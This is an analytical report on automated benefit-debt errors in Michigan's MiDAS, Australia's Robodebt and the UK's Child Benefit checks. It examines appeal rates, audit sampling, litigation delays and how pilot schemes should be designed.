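Michigan's judges rejected the agency's fraud findings far more often than the Australian tribunal rejected debts. A February 2016 state audit found that they had affirmed only 8% of the findings that came before them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*. In the other 92%, they reversed the finding, modified it, dismissed the case or sent it back to the agency. The news report does not give separate figures for these outcomes. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) calls the figure a "92% error rate", which is too strong, because a modified finding may stand in part and a case sent back to the agency is still undecided.

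The judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud. The agency was losing most appeals of every kind, so more general faults, such as missing documents, probably explain some of the 92%.

The agency later reviewed cases that nobody had appealed, which allows a rare check on whether appealed cases are representative. Staff reversed 85% of the findings made by computer alone, so in this instance the appeals gave roughly the right picture. The comparison is inexact because the 92% figure for appeals includes undecided cases and may include findings that staff had worked on. Across all the unappealed cases, the reversal rate was 70%. On either figure, fraud was not proven against most of the people who had not appealed.

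Counting overturned findings as a share of all cases, as the Australian department did, would have hidden Michigan's errors. Michigan's review left out 4,955 cases already resolved through appeals. If judges had upheld 8% of those findings too, about 4,560 would have been overturned, or 7% of all 67,739 appealed and unappealed cases. An official could have said that 93% of the findings stood, even though the agency later abandoned about 70% of those nobody had appealed.

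### Who appeals

To appeal, a person has to receive the notice, understand it, think it is wrong and have the time and evidence to fight it. People who know they have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, but people who have moved house or lost their payslips are more likely both to get a false debt and to leave it unchallenged. In April 2016 Michigan's auditors said that the state's unemployment agency needed to do more to tell people why it was accusing them of fraud (FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016)).

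The resulting distortion can go either way. In this invented example an agency makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2,000 of them wrong, and the tribunal always reaches the right answer:

| Wrong decisions appealed | Right decisions appealed | Reversal rate | True share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 (3%) | 40 (0.5%) | 60% | 20% |
| 10 (0.5%) | 40 (0.5%) | 20% | 20% |
| 4 (0.2%) | 40 (0.5%) | 9% | 20% |

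The general rule is simplest in odds, meaning the number of wrong decisions for each right one:

odds among appeals = odds among all decisions × (appeal rate for wrong decisions ÷ appeal rate for right ones)

In Michigan, the odds that a finding was wrong were 92 to 8, or 11.5, among appeals and 85 to 15, or about 5.7, among unappealed computer-only cases. The wrongly accused were therefore about twice as likely to appeal as the rightly accused. Using the 70% figure for all unappealed cases instead, they were about five times as likely. Both results are rough, because they count as wrong every finding that judges did not affirm. Nobody could have calculated either one before the agency reviewed the unappealed cases, so a reversal rate alone can't show how many decisions are wrong.

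Robodebt appeals may instead have understated the share of debts that were legally unsound. The tribunal changed 36% of the debts it decided, but from 2017–18 the department was using averaging in more than half of the debts it calculated, possibly with no better evidence for most of them. People who never replied were the most likely to have their income averaged and probably among the least likely to appeal.

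In Centrelink's 2015 pilot, only 2% of people appealed, which the department noted was below the normal rate. Reviewers had finished eight of those appeals by then and changed the debt in seven, mostly by small amounts. Those seven changes were a good reason to check some of the debts that nobody had appealed, even though a low appeal rate can mean that people accept their debts.

### How many files to check

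In a sampled audit, a human auditor fully re-examines decisions drawn at random, whether or not anyone complained. This avoids the distortion because the people affected do not choose which cases the auditor sees.

Suppose a share *e* of all decisions is wrong. The chance that one random file is right is 1 − *e*, so the chance that all of *n* files are right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

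1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If 5% of decisions are wrong, an audit of 59 randomly chosen files has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because the chance that all 59 are correct is 0.95^59, or just under 5%.

| Share of decisions wrong | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 85% | 2 |

The formula does not include the size of the programme. As long as the sample is a small part of the total, 59 files are as informative about 783,000 decisions as about 20,000. An agency that automates can therefore learn just as much by auditing a much smaller fraction of its work.

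Finding one error proves little, because every office makes some. An agency also needs to know roughly how many there are. If a share *p* of the sampled files is wrong, the true share will usually lie within this range, which captures it about 95% of the time:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If 85 of 100 sampled files are wrong, the true share is roughly 78% to 92%. That range is too wide for working out refunds but narrow enough to justify stopping automatic findings. Michigan's agency could have sampled 100 fraud findings in early 2014 and learned that most of them would fail a proper review, but it continued making automatic findings for another year and a half.

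These calculations assume that the reviewer can recognise an error. If she notices only a share *d* of the wrong decisions she sees, *e* in the first formula becomes *e* × *d*. When 5% of decisions are wrong and she catches half of those, she needs 119 files instead of 59. If she applies the faulty rule herself, *d* is zero and no sample is large enough to reveal the error. A Centrelink reviewer who relied on averaged income would have confirmed every false debt that averaging produced.

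Something similar may have happened in Michigan. Clay Tierney, who led the MiDAS project, testified that he and Stephen Geskey had looked into an alleged tendency to treat all overpayments as fraud and "did not find that to be the case", according to the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

A useful audit of Robodebt would have required fortnightly payroll records from employers, including those for people who had never replied. The department still had the legal power to demand these records. Its staff used to investigate 20,000 cases a year, so at that pace 100 cases would have taken them about a day and a half, though employers would have taken longer to answer.

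An audit after the launch would have shown how large the errors were and whom they affected. But the department's own comparison in 2014 had already shown that averaging was unreliable.

### Signals that arrive sooner

An audit takes weeks and an appeal can take most of a year, but agencies produce other figures every day. These are less exact, and several were available well before the systems stopped:

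| When | What someone could have seen | Time before the practice ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2014 | Michigan had established over 26,000 fraud cases in a year, five times the average | 8 months |
| April 2015 | More than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a Michigan judge | 4 months |
| August 2015 | Reviewers had changed seven of the eight appealed debts they had finished in Centrelink's pilot | Over 4 years |
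| January 2017 | The Ombudsman received 459 complaints about Centrelink's data matching in a month | 34 months |
| March 2017 | Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | 32 months |
| April 2017 | Centrelink had reduced 22,666 debts | Almost 31 months |

A sudden jump in the number of people flagged is usually the earliest of these signals. A jump doesn't prove an error, because better software might find fraud that staff had missed, but fraud itself is unlikely to increase fivefold in a year. Steve Gray, the claimants' advocate, told Michigan Public in August 2015 that fraud accounted for only 2% to 3% of benefits paid. An agency can compare its findings with such an outside estimate and check a sample of cases if the two differ widely.

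Non-response matters most where a system treats silence as evidence, as MiDAS did in Michigan. The number of unreturned questionnaires there was therefore also a count of weakly supported accusations. Australia's billing records contained a similar measure. Between July 2016 and January 2017, the department added its 10% recovery fee to 71% of debts. The system added the fee automatically if the person had not been in contact, or had said that nothing personal had stopped them from declaring their income accurately. The 71% therefore somewhat overstates how many people were silent, but it shows how rarely the department had heard an explanation.

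Phone calls can reveal confusion within days if someone counts them by subject. When the Australian department analysed its complaints in January 2017, it found that people did not understand the first letter and were ringing the wrong unit. In Michigan, people who rang the collections unit to question a finding had to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free lines. Debra Singleton, who headed the collections unit, said she did not know about the high error rate and had no power to stop collections.

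Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director, received an update on MiDAS every week or two but said she was unaware of any "issues" beyond "a hiccup here or there". Regular updates are of little use if a director has not decided in advance what figures would make her stop the system.

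## Why did the courts take years to correct decisions made in bulk?

Courts can rule against an agency that ignores its own warning figures, but Robodebt had been fully online for more than three years before a court case ended debts based on averaged income alone. In Michigan, the unemployment agency had already switched off its automatic fraud findings when Grant Bauserman filed his class action. In both cases, the courts then spent much longer on what the government owed the people it had wrongly pursued.

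### Two timelines

| Australia | What happened | Time since full launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2016 | The online system opens nationally | – |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, sitting on the tribunal, rules that averaging cannot prove a debt | 6 months |
| February 2019 | A recipient named Masterson challenges her debt in the Federal Court | 2 years 5 months |
| November 2019 | The government concedes a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and stops relying on averaging alone. The Prygodicz class action begins | 3 years 2 months |
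| May 2020 | The government announces refunds | 3 years 8 months |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a A$112 million settlement | 4 years 9 months |
| July 2023 | The Royal Commission reports | 6 years 10 months |
| September 2024 | Lawyers for the group appeal against the 2021 settlement | 8 years |
| June 2026 | The Federal Court approves a further A$475 million | 9 years 9 months |

| Michigan | What happened | Time since launch |
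| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2013 | MiDAS goes live | – |
| August 2015 | The automatic fraud findings end | 1 year 10 months |
| September 2015 | Bauserman sues | 1 year 11 months |
| July 2017 | The Court of Appeals rules that he sued too late | 3 years 9 months |
| 2019 | The state Supreme Court overturns that ruling | Over 5 years |
| July 2022 | The Supreme Court allows the claim for damages | 8 years 9 months |
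| January 2024 | A court approves the $20 million settlement | 10 years 3 months |

The Australian litigation did stop the error. Carney recounts in *Run-away Robodebt Train Derailed* that the government gave up on Amato's case and abandoned the scheme the next morning. Bauserman's suit came too late to do that, so it was about money. It may have sped up his own case, since the agency had left his protest unresolved for months but cancelled its findings against him three weeks after he sued. Getting damages took more than eight years, whereas another suit, which claimants brought in federal court in 2015, got the agency to change a practice in less than two, through the February 2017 settlement over wage records.

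In Australia, the delay also gave the department time to open new cases. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) to the Royal Commission lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the two later versions of the scheme, so about four-fifths of the reviews began after early 2017, around the time of Carney's ruling or later.

### One applicant at a time

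Carney's ruling cancelled one person's debt. Everyone else's stood until they applied too.

The tribunal could handle a single application fairly quickly. In 2023–24 it resolved half of its cases about Services Australia's decisions within 16 weeks, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. But at 13,000 decisions a year, it would have needed 33 years to hear all 433,000 people in the Federal Court case. Hardly any of them applied. Carney later calculated that the tribunal had dealt with only 5 in every 10,000 of the false debts.

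A ruling from a higher court would have settled the law for everyone. First-tier tribunal rulings did not bind other tribunal members or the department in its other cases, and later applicants could not cite them because the tribunal did not publish them.

### Losing without appealing or complying

The department had a chance to defend averaging before Carney ruled. He asked it specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. Kyrou reports that it did not attend, and that its written reply skipped two of his questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. After losing, the department neither appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions, nor accepted the ruling and stopped averaging.

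The department's lawyers decided against appealing because they could find no error of law in the rulings. If the lawyers were right, averaging could not prove a debt and the department should not have been using it. The department kept using it because some tribunal members still accepted the method. Those members may not have known about the contrary rulings. The department did not mention the rulings in later cases, although the government's own standards for fair conduct in litigation required it to.

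On at least one occasion, in May 2018, someone recommended against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. That one recommendation doesn't show that secrecy was the reason for every decision not to appeal. The Royal Commission also found that nobody had told the department's secretary, its most senior official, about the adverse rulings.

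The appeal system relied on the department to appeal the rulings it lost, because a recipient who had won had nothing to appeal. Recipients who lost could have appealed to the second tier, but most applicants had no lawyer to tell them that the legal point was worth pursuing. The judge who approved the 2021 settlement thought the government could have spared many people hardship by heeding the tribunal's rulings, or by appealing so that a court could decide the question.

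### Wiping a debt to avoid a ruling

Courts normally decide a question of law only when a live dispute depends on it. Masterson lodged her case in February 2019, and in May, as the hearing approached, the government wiped her debt, which left the judge nothing to decide. The government wiped Amato's debt too, but it had already taken money from her and would not pay interest on it. According to Carney, Amato's case survived only because of that disagreement.

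Wiping a debt was a bargain for the government. The average refund was a little under A$2,000, while the scheme had collected about A$751 million in total, according to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest settlement. If losing a test case meant repaying all of it, wiping one debt was cheaper unless the government's chance of losing was below about one in 375,000. (This assumes that wiping the debt ended the matter. Other people could still sue, but each would have to start again.)

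A class action is much harder to end by cancelling the debts of the people who bring it. Katherine Prygodicz, after whom the robodebt case is named, had twice faced demands for more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. If the government had cancelled her debt and those of the other five lead applicants, the rest of the group would still have had their claims, and any settlement for the group needed a judge's approval.

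But the first settlement came before the public knew what ministers and officials had known. Under that settlement, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement for the failures*, the government paid interest, promised not to pursue certain invalid debts, and accepted that some of its decisions were not valid. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence. With the government's consent, Beach set aside the 2021 orders and let the group add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. The group had already alleged actual knowledge in the original case, so the evidence had probably changed more than the accusation.

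### A deadline that passed before the harm

Bauserman had six months to bring his claim. Michigan's agency argued that the six months began when it sent him its notices on December 3, 2014. His deadline to sue over the seizure of his tax refund would then have been June 3, 2015, but the agency didn't take the refund until June 16. Teddy Broe, who joined the suit later, would have run out of time in January 2015, three months before he first wrote to contest the decision.

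The courts took more than three years to decide when the six months began. The Court of Appeals accepted the agency's argument in 2017. Two years later the Michigan Supreme Court held that the harm was the loss of property, so the six months began when the agency took the money. This meant Bauserman and Broe had sued in time, but a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had not.

By then the agency had returned the money it had taken from Bauserman and Broe, and it argued that they could not also seek damages under the state constitution because they had other remedies. In July 2022 the court rejected this argument by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that a right without a remedy is not really a right, and that the unemployment law offered no adequate remedy for taking someone's property without a fair hearing. Two dissenters said that only the legislature could create a right to damages.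 The third would have kept an older test, under which the claim failed.

After almost seven years, the plaintiffs had won only the right to pursue their claim. The court had to assume at that stage that their account was true, so its ruling did not establish that the agency had violated anyone's rights.

The agency could take the money without first winning a case, so it had less reason to want a quick decision and could wait more easily than the people it took the money from. Carr describes claimants who lost their homes or went bankrupt, and some who were still failing credit checks years afterwards, none of which is repaired by returning a tax refund.

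### The Medicaid correction

American regulators took only weeks to act on the Medicaid renewal error of 2023, when software in many states checked eligibility by household instead of by individual. States had stopped removing people from Medicaid during the pandemic and resumed that April. If the software could not renew a parent automatically, the state sent the family a form. If nobody returned it, the children lost their coverage too, even when the data showed that they qualified.

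On August 30 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme, wrote to every state about the fault and gave them two weeks to check their systems. On September 21, less than six months after the removals resumed, it announced that the nearly half a million people affected would get their cover back. Restoring that cover took longer, because the states still had to find people and re-enrol them.

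CMS could move this fast because nobody had to sue first. It supervised all the states, so one letter reached every faulty system. The rule requiring a separate decision for each person was already in force. CMS also had financial power over the states, because the federal government pays at least half of most Medicaid costs. A law from December 2022 let CMS penalise states that broke the renewal rules and order them to stop removing people over missing paperwork. States could restore cover from their own records without holding hundreds of thousands of hearings.

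Robodebt had no such supervisor. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could only make recommendations, and the department decided for itself how to respond to the tribunal's rulings. An agency can correct its own mistake quickly if it wants to, and HMRC responded to the Child Benefit errors within weeks, but the Australian department wanted to keep averaging incomes.

Refunding Robodebt payments was harder than restoring Medicaid cover because the government had to trace years of payments. It still announced refunds about six months after conceding Amato's case. Most of the delay before that came from the dispute over whether averaging was lawful. The department had received legal advice on that question before the scheme began.

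### Pausing recovery and publishing rulings

If Michigan had paused recovery during disputes, Bauserman would have kept his tax refund and the agency would have had a reason to answer his protest sooner. People with real debts could use such a pause to gain time, though they would still owe the money. A more serious weakness is that the pause would protect only people who knew they had something to dispute. David Vela, the Michigan electrician, did not know until the agency was already taking his pay.

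In November 2023 the Australian government accepted the Royal Commission's recommendation of a pause. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet committed the government to fair and empathetic debt recovery but did not say when a pause would happen or how it would work. Parliament had abolished the six-year limit for recovering old debts in 2016, whereas Michigan had held claimants to six months. The government accepted the recommendation on the six-year limit only "in principle" and promised to consider options.

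The rules on publication have changed more. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish a decision if its president considers that it involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy. Under this rule, a recipient's adviser could have found Carney's ruling and used it in the next case, if the president had noticed it among thousands of others.

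### What happens to repeated losses now

The new tribunal's leaders must look for systemic problems in the cases it receives and report them to ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that the new law revived after the government stopped funding it in 2015. The president can refer an important case to a panel of two or three members, including the president or a deputy, and the agency must take part. Most other members must then take the panel's decision into account in cases they consider similar.

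Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal when he described these powers in 2024, thought they would have led it to address Robodebt by March 2017. He also pointed out that an agency could still avoid a panel ruling by offering the applicant a favourable settlement, much as the government did with Masterson. His answer was that the president could warn ministers and the council at the same time. A warning would make the problem harder to hide but would not oblige the department to stop.

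In August 2024, shortly before the new tribunal opened, the old one cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment, a way of dividing pay that covers parts of two benefit fortnights. The case is known as FTXB. On October 23 the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation of the law, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reports. As in Robodebt, the department had put its own reading ahead of the tribunal's, although this time the ruling and the refusal to follow it were both public, so people could challenge them.

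The same Ombudsman's report found that only two of the four agencies it examined had an agency-wide plan for learning from tribunal cases. It suggested that agencies consider funding a programme of test cases, as the tax office has long done. An agency that funds a test case commits itself to getting a ruling instead of wiping the debt to avoid one.

### Correcting everyone at once

Correcting a whole group of cases at once can help people who never complained, but it reaches fewer of them if they have to apply. Michigan's agency reviewed 62,784 unappealed fraud cases from its own files. The court settlement covered only about 3,000 people, who shared $20 million, or roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The six-month deadline that excluded Williams probably excluded many others too.

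In Australia, the government used its records to refund about 381,000 people. For the later compensation, people had to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of March 6, 2026, though the court later admitted people who had registered by mid-May. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered. The two groups had different eligibility rules, but the gap suggests that many people miss out when they have to apply.

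The A$475 million comes to A$3,800 for each person who registered, or about A$3,500 after deducting the A$35 million that the court awarded to the company that funded the litigation. The funder went to the appeals court over its share in August 2026 (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). The government expected to pay the compensation before the end of the year, a decade after the online system opened.

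### Objections to the new system

Parliament has already begun changing the new tribunal so that it decides cases faster. In February 2026 it passed a law allowing more decisions without an oral hearing (Hall and Wilcox, *No hearing?*, 2026). A further bill was still before Parliament in August. In the speech *Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*, Wallace (2026), an MP and barrister, complained that the tribunal needed more repairs less than two years after it opened, at a cost of around a billion dollars.

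*Law Council of Australia notes equity issues in ART reform bill* (Neilson, 2026) reports more specific objections from the council, which represents the legal profession. The tribunal would lose its power to reconsider its own decisions, and its registrars could make more orders that involve judging the strength of a case. After an oral decision, the tribunal would give written reasons only if a party asked for them. The council worried about this mainly in migration cases. If the change also applied to benefit cases, it would weaken the new duty to publish, because an applicant who had just won would have little incentive to request written reasons that could help the next person.

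Carney thinks officials can misuse the exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests, and he regrets that the government kept it. He believes the reforms will prevent another Robodebt anyway. He is more concerned about how few people reached the tribunal. The new law lets the tribunal do much more with a case like the one he decided in March 2017, but only if someone brings one.

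## Why did trial runs fail to prevent the harm?

A trial run can catch an error before anyone has to appeal against it. Robodebt's 2015 pilot in Australia covered 2,600 people, and HMRC's pilot of the UK Child Benefit checks covered 3,656. Both were large enough to reveal a widespread error. But Robodebt's trials measured how many debts the method produced, which gives little indication of how many were real. HMRC overlooked a warning in its pilot's results and changed its process after the pilot.

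### Robodebt's trial stages

| Stage | Cases | How the department chose them | How people responded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, phase one (2015) | 1,000 | At random, from people with debts for 2010–11 | By phone, to staff |
| Pilot, phase two (2015) | 1,600 | At random, from risk categories over three years | By phone, to contact-centre staff |
| Interim process (from July 2015) | 100,000 | The next-highest risk scores | By phone, to a compliance officer |
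| Limited online release (July 2016) | About 1,000 | From the remaining discrepancies | On a website |
| Full online release (September 2016) | All the rest | No further selection | On a website |

The pilot largely tested how to handle phone calls. In phase one, staff at one site worked out the debt before the person rang, and staff at another did so during the call. In phase two, contact-centre staff calculated the debt and passed harder cases to a processing team. The department also wanted to know whether people would accept the tax office's figures.

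Most of the debts in the pilot probably relied on averaged tax data. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, 40 of every 100 people got in touch after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax data. If the department used the same data for the 60 who didn't respond, it assessed 80 of every 100 people that way. The pilot produced a debt in 69.6% of cases, or about 70 of every 100. At most 20 of those debts could have rested on other evidence, so at least 50 relied on the tax data. The 69.6% figure therefore mostly measures how often income averaging produces a debt. To learn whether the debts were real, the department could have asked employers for the fortnightly pay of a hundred of these people.

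The results also came late. The Ombudsman places the pilot before the government approved the scheme, but the pilot's final report is dated August 25, 2015. A Cabinet committee had approved the scheme in March, and the interim process had been running since July 1. Of the 45 people who had appealed, nine had withdrawn and 28 were still waiting for a decision. A pattern of appeals from the pilot was beginning to emerge in November 2016, according to an internal email cited in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people referred to it by the Royal Commission. Officials did not find the pattern concerning, and by then the online system had been open nationally for two months.

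The interim phase made the scheme look safer than the online version would be, because the cases were higher-risk and people who responded still spoke to an officer. The full release removed that conversation and added the weaker cases at the same time.

The department could not have kept investigating manually at the scale it wanted. It expected 867,000 interventions over three years but had staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*.

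Only the July 2016 release let the public use the website, and it began about two months before the full release. The department had originally planned the full release for July 1 too, which would have left no time for a public trial. People had 21 days to respond before the system could raise a debt, and a tribunal ruling would take months more. The trial could have shown whether people understood the letters and web pages, but it was too short to show whether the debts would survive a challenge.

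A small test could have found the confusing pages without 1,000 real cases. When the department redesigned the system in February 2017, it tested the new version with 26 customers, and the Ombudsman found the result easier to use. If a page confuses one person in ten, there is a 94% chance that it will confuse at least one of 26 testers. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, who worked on the Ombudsman's investigation, argue in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* for testing new systems as early as possible with the public, service staff and oversight bodies. They concede that criticism of an early prototype could put a project at risk. They also point out that a 2007 government guide, which the department had helped to write, had foreshadowed most of Robodebt's problems.

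User tests, however, can miss errors that testers cannot see. A tester who confirms the correct annual income total has no way of knowing that the software will spread it over the wrong fortnights. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies test new programmes with recipients in mind and consult frontline staff, but these measures have the same limit.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman recommended that any further rollout be incremental, and the department accepted the recommendation. Figures in the Ombudsman's 2019 follow-up imply that the department then sent an average of 42,000 first letters a month between May 2017 and August 2018, up from about 23,000 a month in the previous ten months. The Ombudsman had not specified in the recommendation what results would justify each increase.

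### What HMRC piloted and what it released

HMRC's pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC gave the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen Child Benefit claimants, and the Home Office searched a year of airline data for absences of twelve weeks or more. The search produced 4,262 matches. HMRC set aside 79 for reasons such as a claimant's death or government service abroad. Experienced staff then checked payroll records and removed another 527 people who seemed to still be working in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the country.

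It judged 61% of those claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments and that the full programme would return about £14 for every £1 spent.

According to the National Audit Office, three things then changed:

- HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process when the experienced staff it had planned to use were delayed.
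- It sent people who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. The pilot had shown that it needed more information about people with rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but it did not test the longer form.
- The Home Office search covered five years instead of one. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout began, because the proportion of claimants matched was about the same as before.

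A five-year search finds people who spent a few months abroad long ago and came home. It even flagged some parents for absences before their child was born.

A cross-government board that oversees data sharing reviewed the pilot's results in April 2025. In May, HMRC's operations, analysis and policy staff decided on the new letter and the later payroll check at a workshop. In June HMRC asked the board to support a wider rollout, and final approval came in July. HMRC did not tell the board about the changes, and the rules did not require it to, so the board backed the rollout on evidence from a process that HMRC had already decided to change.

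The rollout began slowly enough to serve as a second pilot, this time of the new process. But claimants had a month to respond, and HMRC had closed only about one in eight of the first 2,000 or so cases when it sped up the rollout in mid-September.

### Why the figures for eligible families differ

The Audit Office compared the two stages by counting everyone HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check cleared. Including them lowers the pilot's share of ineligible claimants from 61% to 54%.

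| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Cleared after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| People HMRC suspended and later cleared | 1,411 | 14,156 |

HMRC attributes the drop from 54% to 38% to its decision during the rollout to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of proof, so some of the 14,156 may not have been eligible. The pilot, however, may have overcounted ineligible people, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply and counted them as ineligible. Some of them may have missed the letter.

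Even so, if HMRC had done the payroll check first, it would have spared 5,327 people a suspension, or 38% of those it later cleared. About 48% of the 18,467 people still suspended would have been eligible, compared with 39% in the pilot. The remaining gap must have other causes, such as the longer search or the easier phone confirmation.

The April figure of 59% is a better estimate of the share of suspended families who were eligible across the whole rollout than the 71% HMRC has also given. The 71% cannot cover all 23,794, because the share would reach only 62% even if every undecided claimant turned out to be eligible. It probably covers only the cases HMRC had closed at the time. By the end of December 2025, HMRC had closed 93% of the eligible cases but only 10% of the ineligible ones, so about 94% of the closed cases were eligible. That share fell as HMRC closed more ineligible cases,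 and it would have passed 71% in January or February, when about 60% of the ineligible cases were closed.

### The warning in the pilot's own results

The changes after the pilot made the harm worse, but the pilot's results already implied harm on this scale. HMRC planned to find 20,475 ineligible claims in the first year. At the pilot's success rate, that would have meant suspending about 33,300 people, almost 13,000 of them eligible. The rollout suspended 14,156 eligible people. Over five years, HMRC planned to find 75,000 ineligible claims, which implied suspending about 47,000 eligible families even with the payroll check in place.

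HMRC knew that some eligible people would be affected, but expected them to make up less than 1% of all recipients and to face a "small additional administrational burden". One percent of the 6.9 million families on Child Benefit is 69,000. Eligible people whose payments were suspended also lost income. At 2026–27 rates, a parent of two receives £44.95 a week, so an eight-week suspension would leave her about £360 short until HMRC repaid it. HMRC could not say how long people waited on average, but in mid-November 2025 it had still not cleared about 3,400 of the eligible claimants.

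During the pilot, HMRC tracked suspected fraud and the losses it had prevented, but had no comparable measure of the harm to eligible people. It took the high share of ineligible claims as support for suspending payments immediately, although 39% of the people whose payments it suspended were eligible.

Checking the pilot's results for particular groups might have revealed more. Flight data cannot show that someone flew out of Belfast, landed in Dublin on the way back and drove home. About 800 people in the rollout lived in Northern Ireland. If the pilot had the same proportion, it included around 120 of them, enough for anyone checking their results separately to notice the problem.

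### The repair and the capped restart

HMRC realised in mid-October that it had to act, and changed the process within two to four weeks. It brought back a simpler payroll check and used it to restore 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let people confirm their eligibility by phone, apologised, gave people four more weeks to respond and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC cited the low compensation and complaint figures as evidence about claimants' experience, but neither figure includes people who waited weeks for their money and never complained.

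HMRC estimated that the rollout still saved £60 million gross, against the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. The estimated saving per ineligible claim, a little over £6,000, was about what it had expected, so the shortfall came from finding fewer ineligible claims than expected. HMRC has yet to work out the cost of fixing the problems, including the cost of handling over 22,500 calls.

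In March 2026 HMRC restarted with 50 new cases a week, and in the second half of April it raised that to 100. A separate team checked how staff handled every case, and staff rang claimants to find out whether they understood the process. HMRC restored the payroll check before any contact with the claimant, added ferry and rail data, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, so an eligible person who is falsely matched has to do some paperwork but loses no income if they reply in time.

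This is much closer to a proper pilot than the 2024 version was, but HMRC may be under pressure to expand it quickly because it still expects broadly the same long-term savings. At the pilot's success rate, HMRC would need to open roughly 500 enquiries a week for four years, five times the April rate, to find the rest of the 75,000 ineligible claims by March 2030.

### What a valid pilot needs

An agency can use a pilot to predict the results of a full release only if both use the same process. If the agency changes the staff, letters, data or order of the checks, it needs to test the changed part again. The new trial can be small. For example, HMRC could have sent its 14-page letter to a few dozen people before sending it to thousands.

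The pilot also has to cover the same kinds of people as the full program. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 flagged people, a pilot limited to the 100 strongest cases would find that 20% owed nothing. If the agency then used the same process to pursue all 1,000, that share would be 74%.

A pilot's results should include how many eligible people were harmed and how badly. Multiplying the share of pilot cases in which this happened by the number of cases planned gives a forecast of how many people the full release would harm, which someone senior can accept or reject before the release. For Child Benefit, the forecast would have been almost 13,000 families harmed in the first year.

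The agency should also decide beforehand what result would make it stop. Suppose it will tolerate one in five of the people it suspends being eligible, and it follows 50 cases to the end. It could stop if 16 or more of the 50 people turn out to be eligible. If the true share is 20%, the agency would halt the programme by mistake only about 3% of the time. If the true share is 39%, as in HMRC's pilot, it would catch the problem about seven times in eight. The 50 cases have to be ones opened together, because the first 50 to close may be unusual. HMRC, for example, handled eligible claimants faster.

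Without such a rule, stopping depends on who is in charge. Karen Harfield, who was responsible for rolling out Robodebt's online system, told the Royal Commission that in early January 2017 she suggested declaring a major incident and checking whether the scheme's original assumptions still held. By her account, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes, her superior angrily dismissed the idea and told her such decisions were not hers to make.

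Finally, a pilot has to last long enough for mistakes to come to light. Suppose an agency makes decisions at a steady rate for four weeks, everyone who appeals does so at once, and each appeal takes 16 weeks. At the end of the four weeks, the agency will have seen no appeal results at all. If it makes decisions for *m* weeks and evaluates the pilot *T* weeks after the start, the share of appeals with a result is

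(*T* − 16) ÷ *m*

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one.

| Weeks of decisions | Evaluation, in weeks from the start | Appeals with a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 4 | 18 | 50% |
| 4 | 20 | 100% |
| 20 | 20 | 20% |

A longer pilot does not solve the problem if the agency evaluates it on the last day. In the bottom row, four-fifths of the appeals are still undecided, so an agency that divided successful appeals by all its decisions would get only a fifth of the eventual rate. Real delays are also longer, because people need time to receive a notice and often have to request an internal review before they can appeal. HMRC did not clear one claimant from its 2024 pilot until May 2026.

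HMRC forecast savings of £366 million over five years, or about £1.4 million a week, so a 16-week delay could put off more than £22 million in savings. An agency that cannot wait for appeals could instead audit a sample of its pilot decisions, which would take only weeks.

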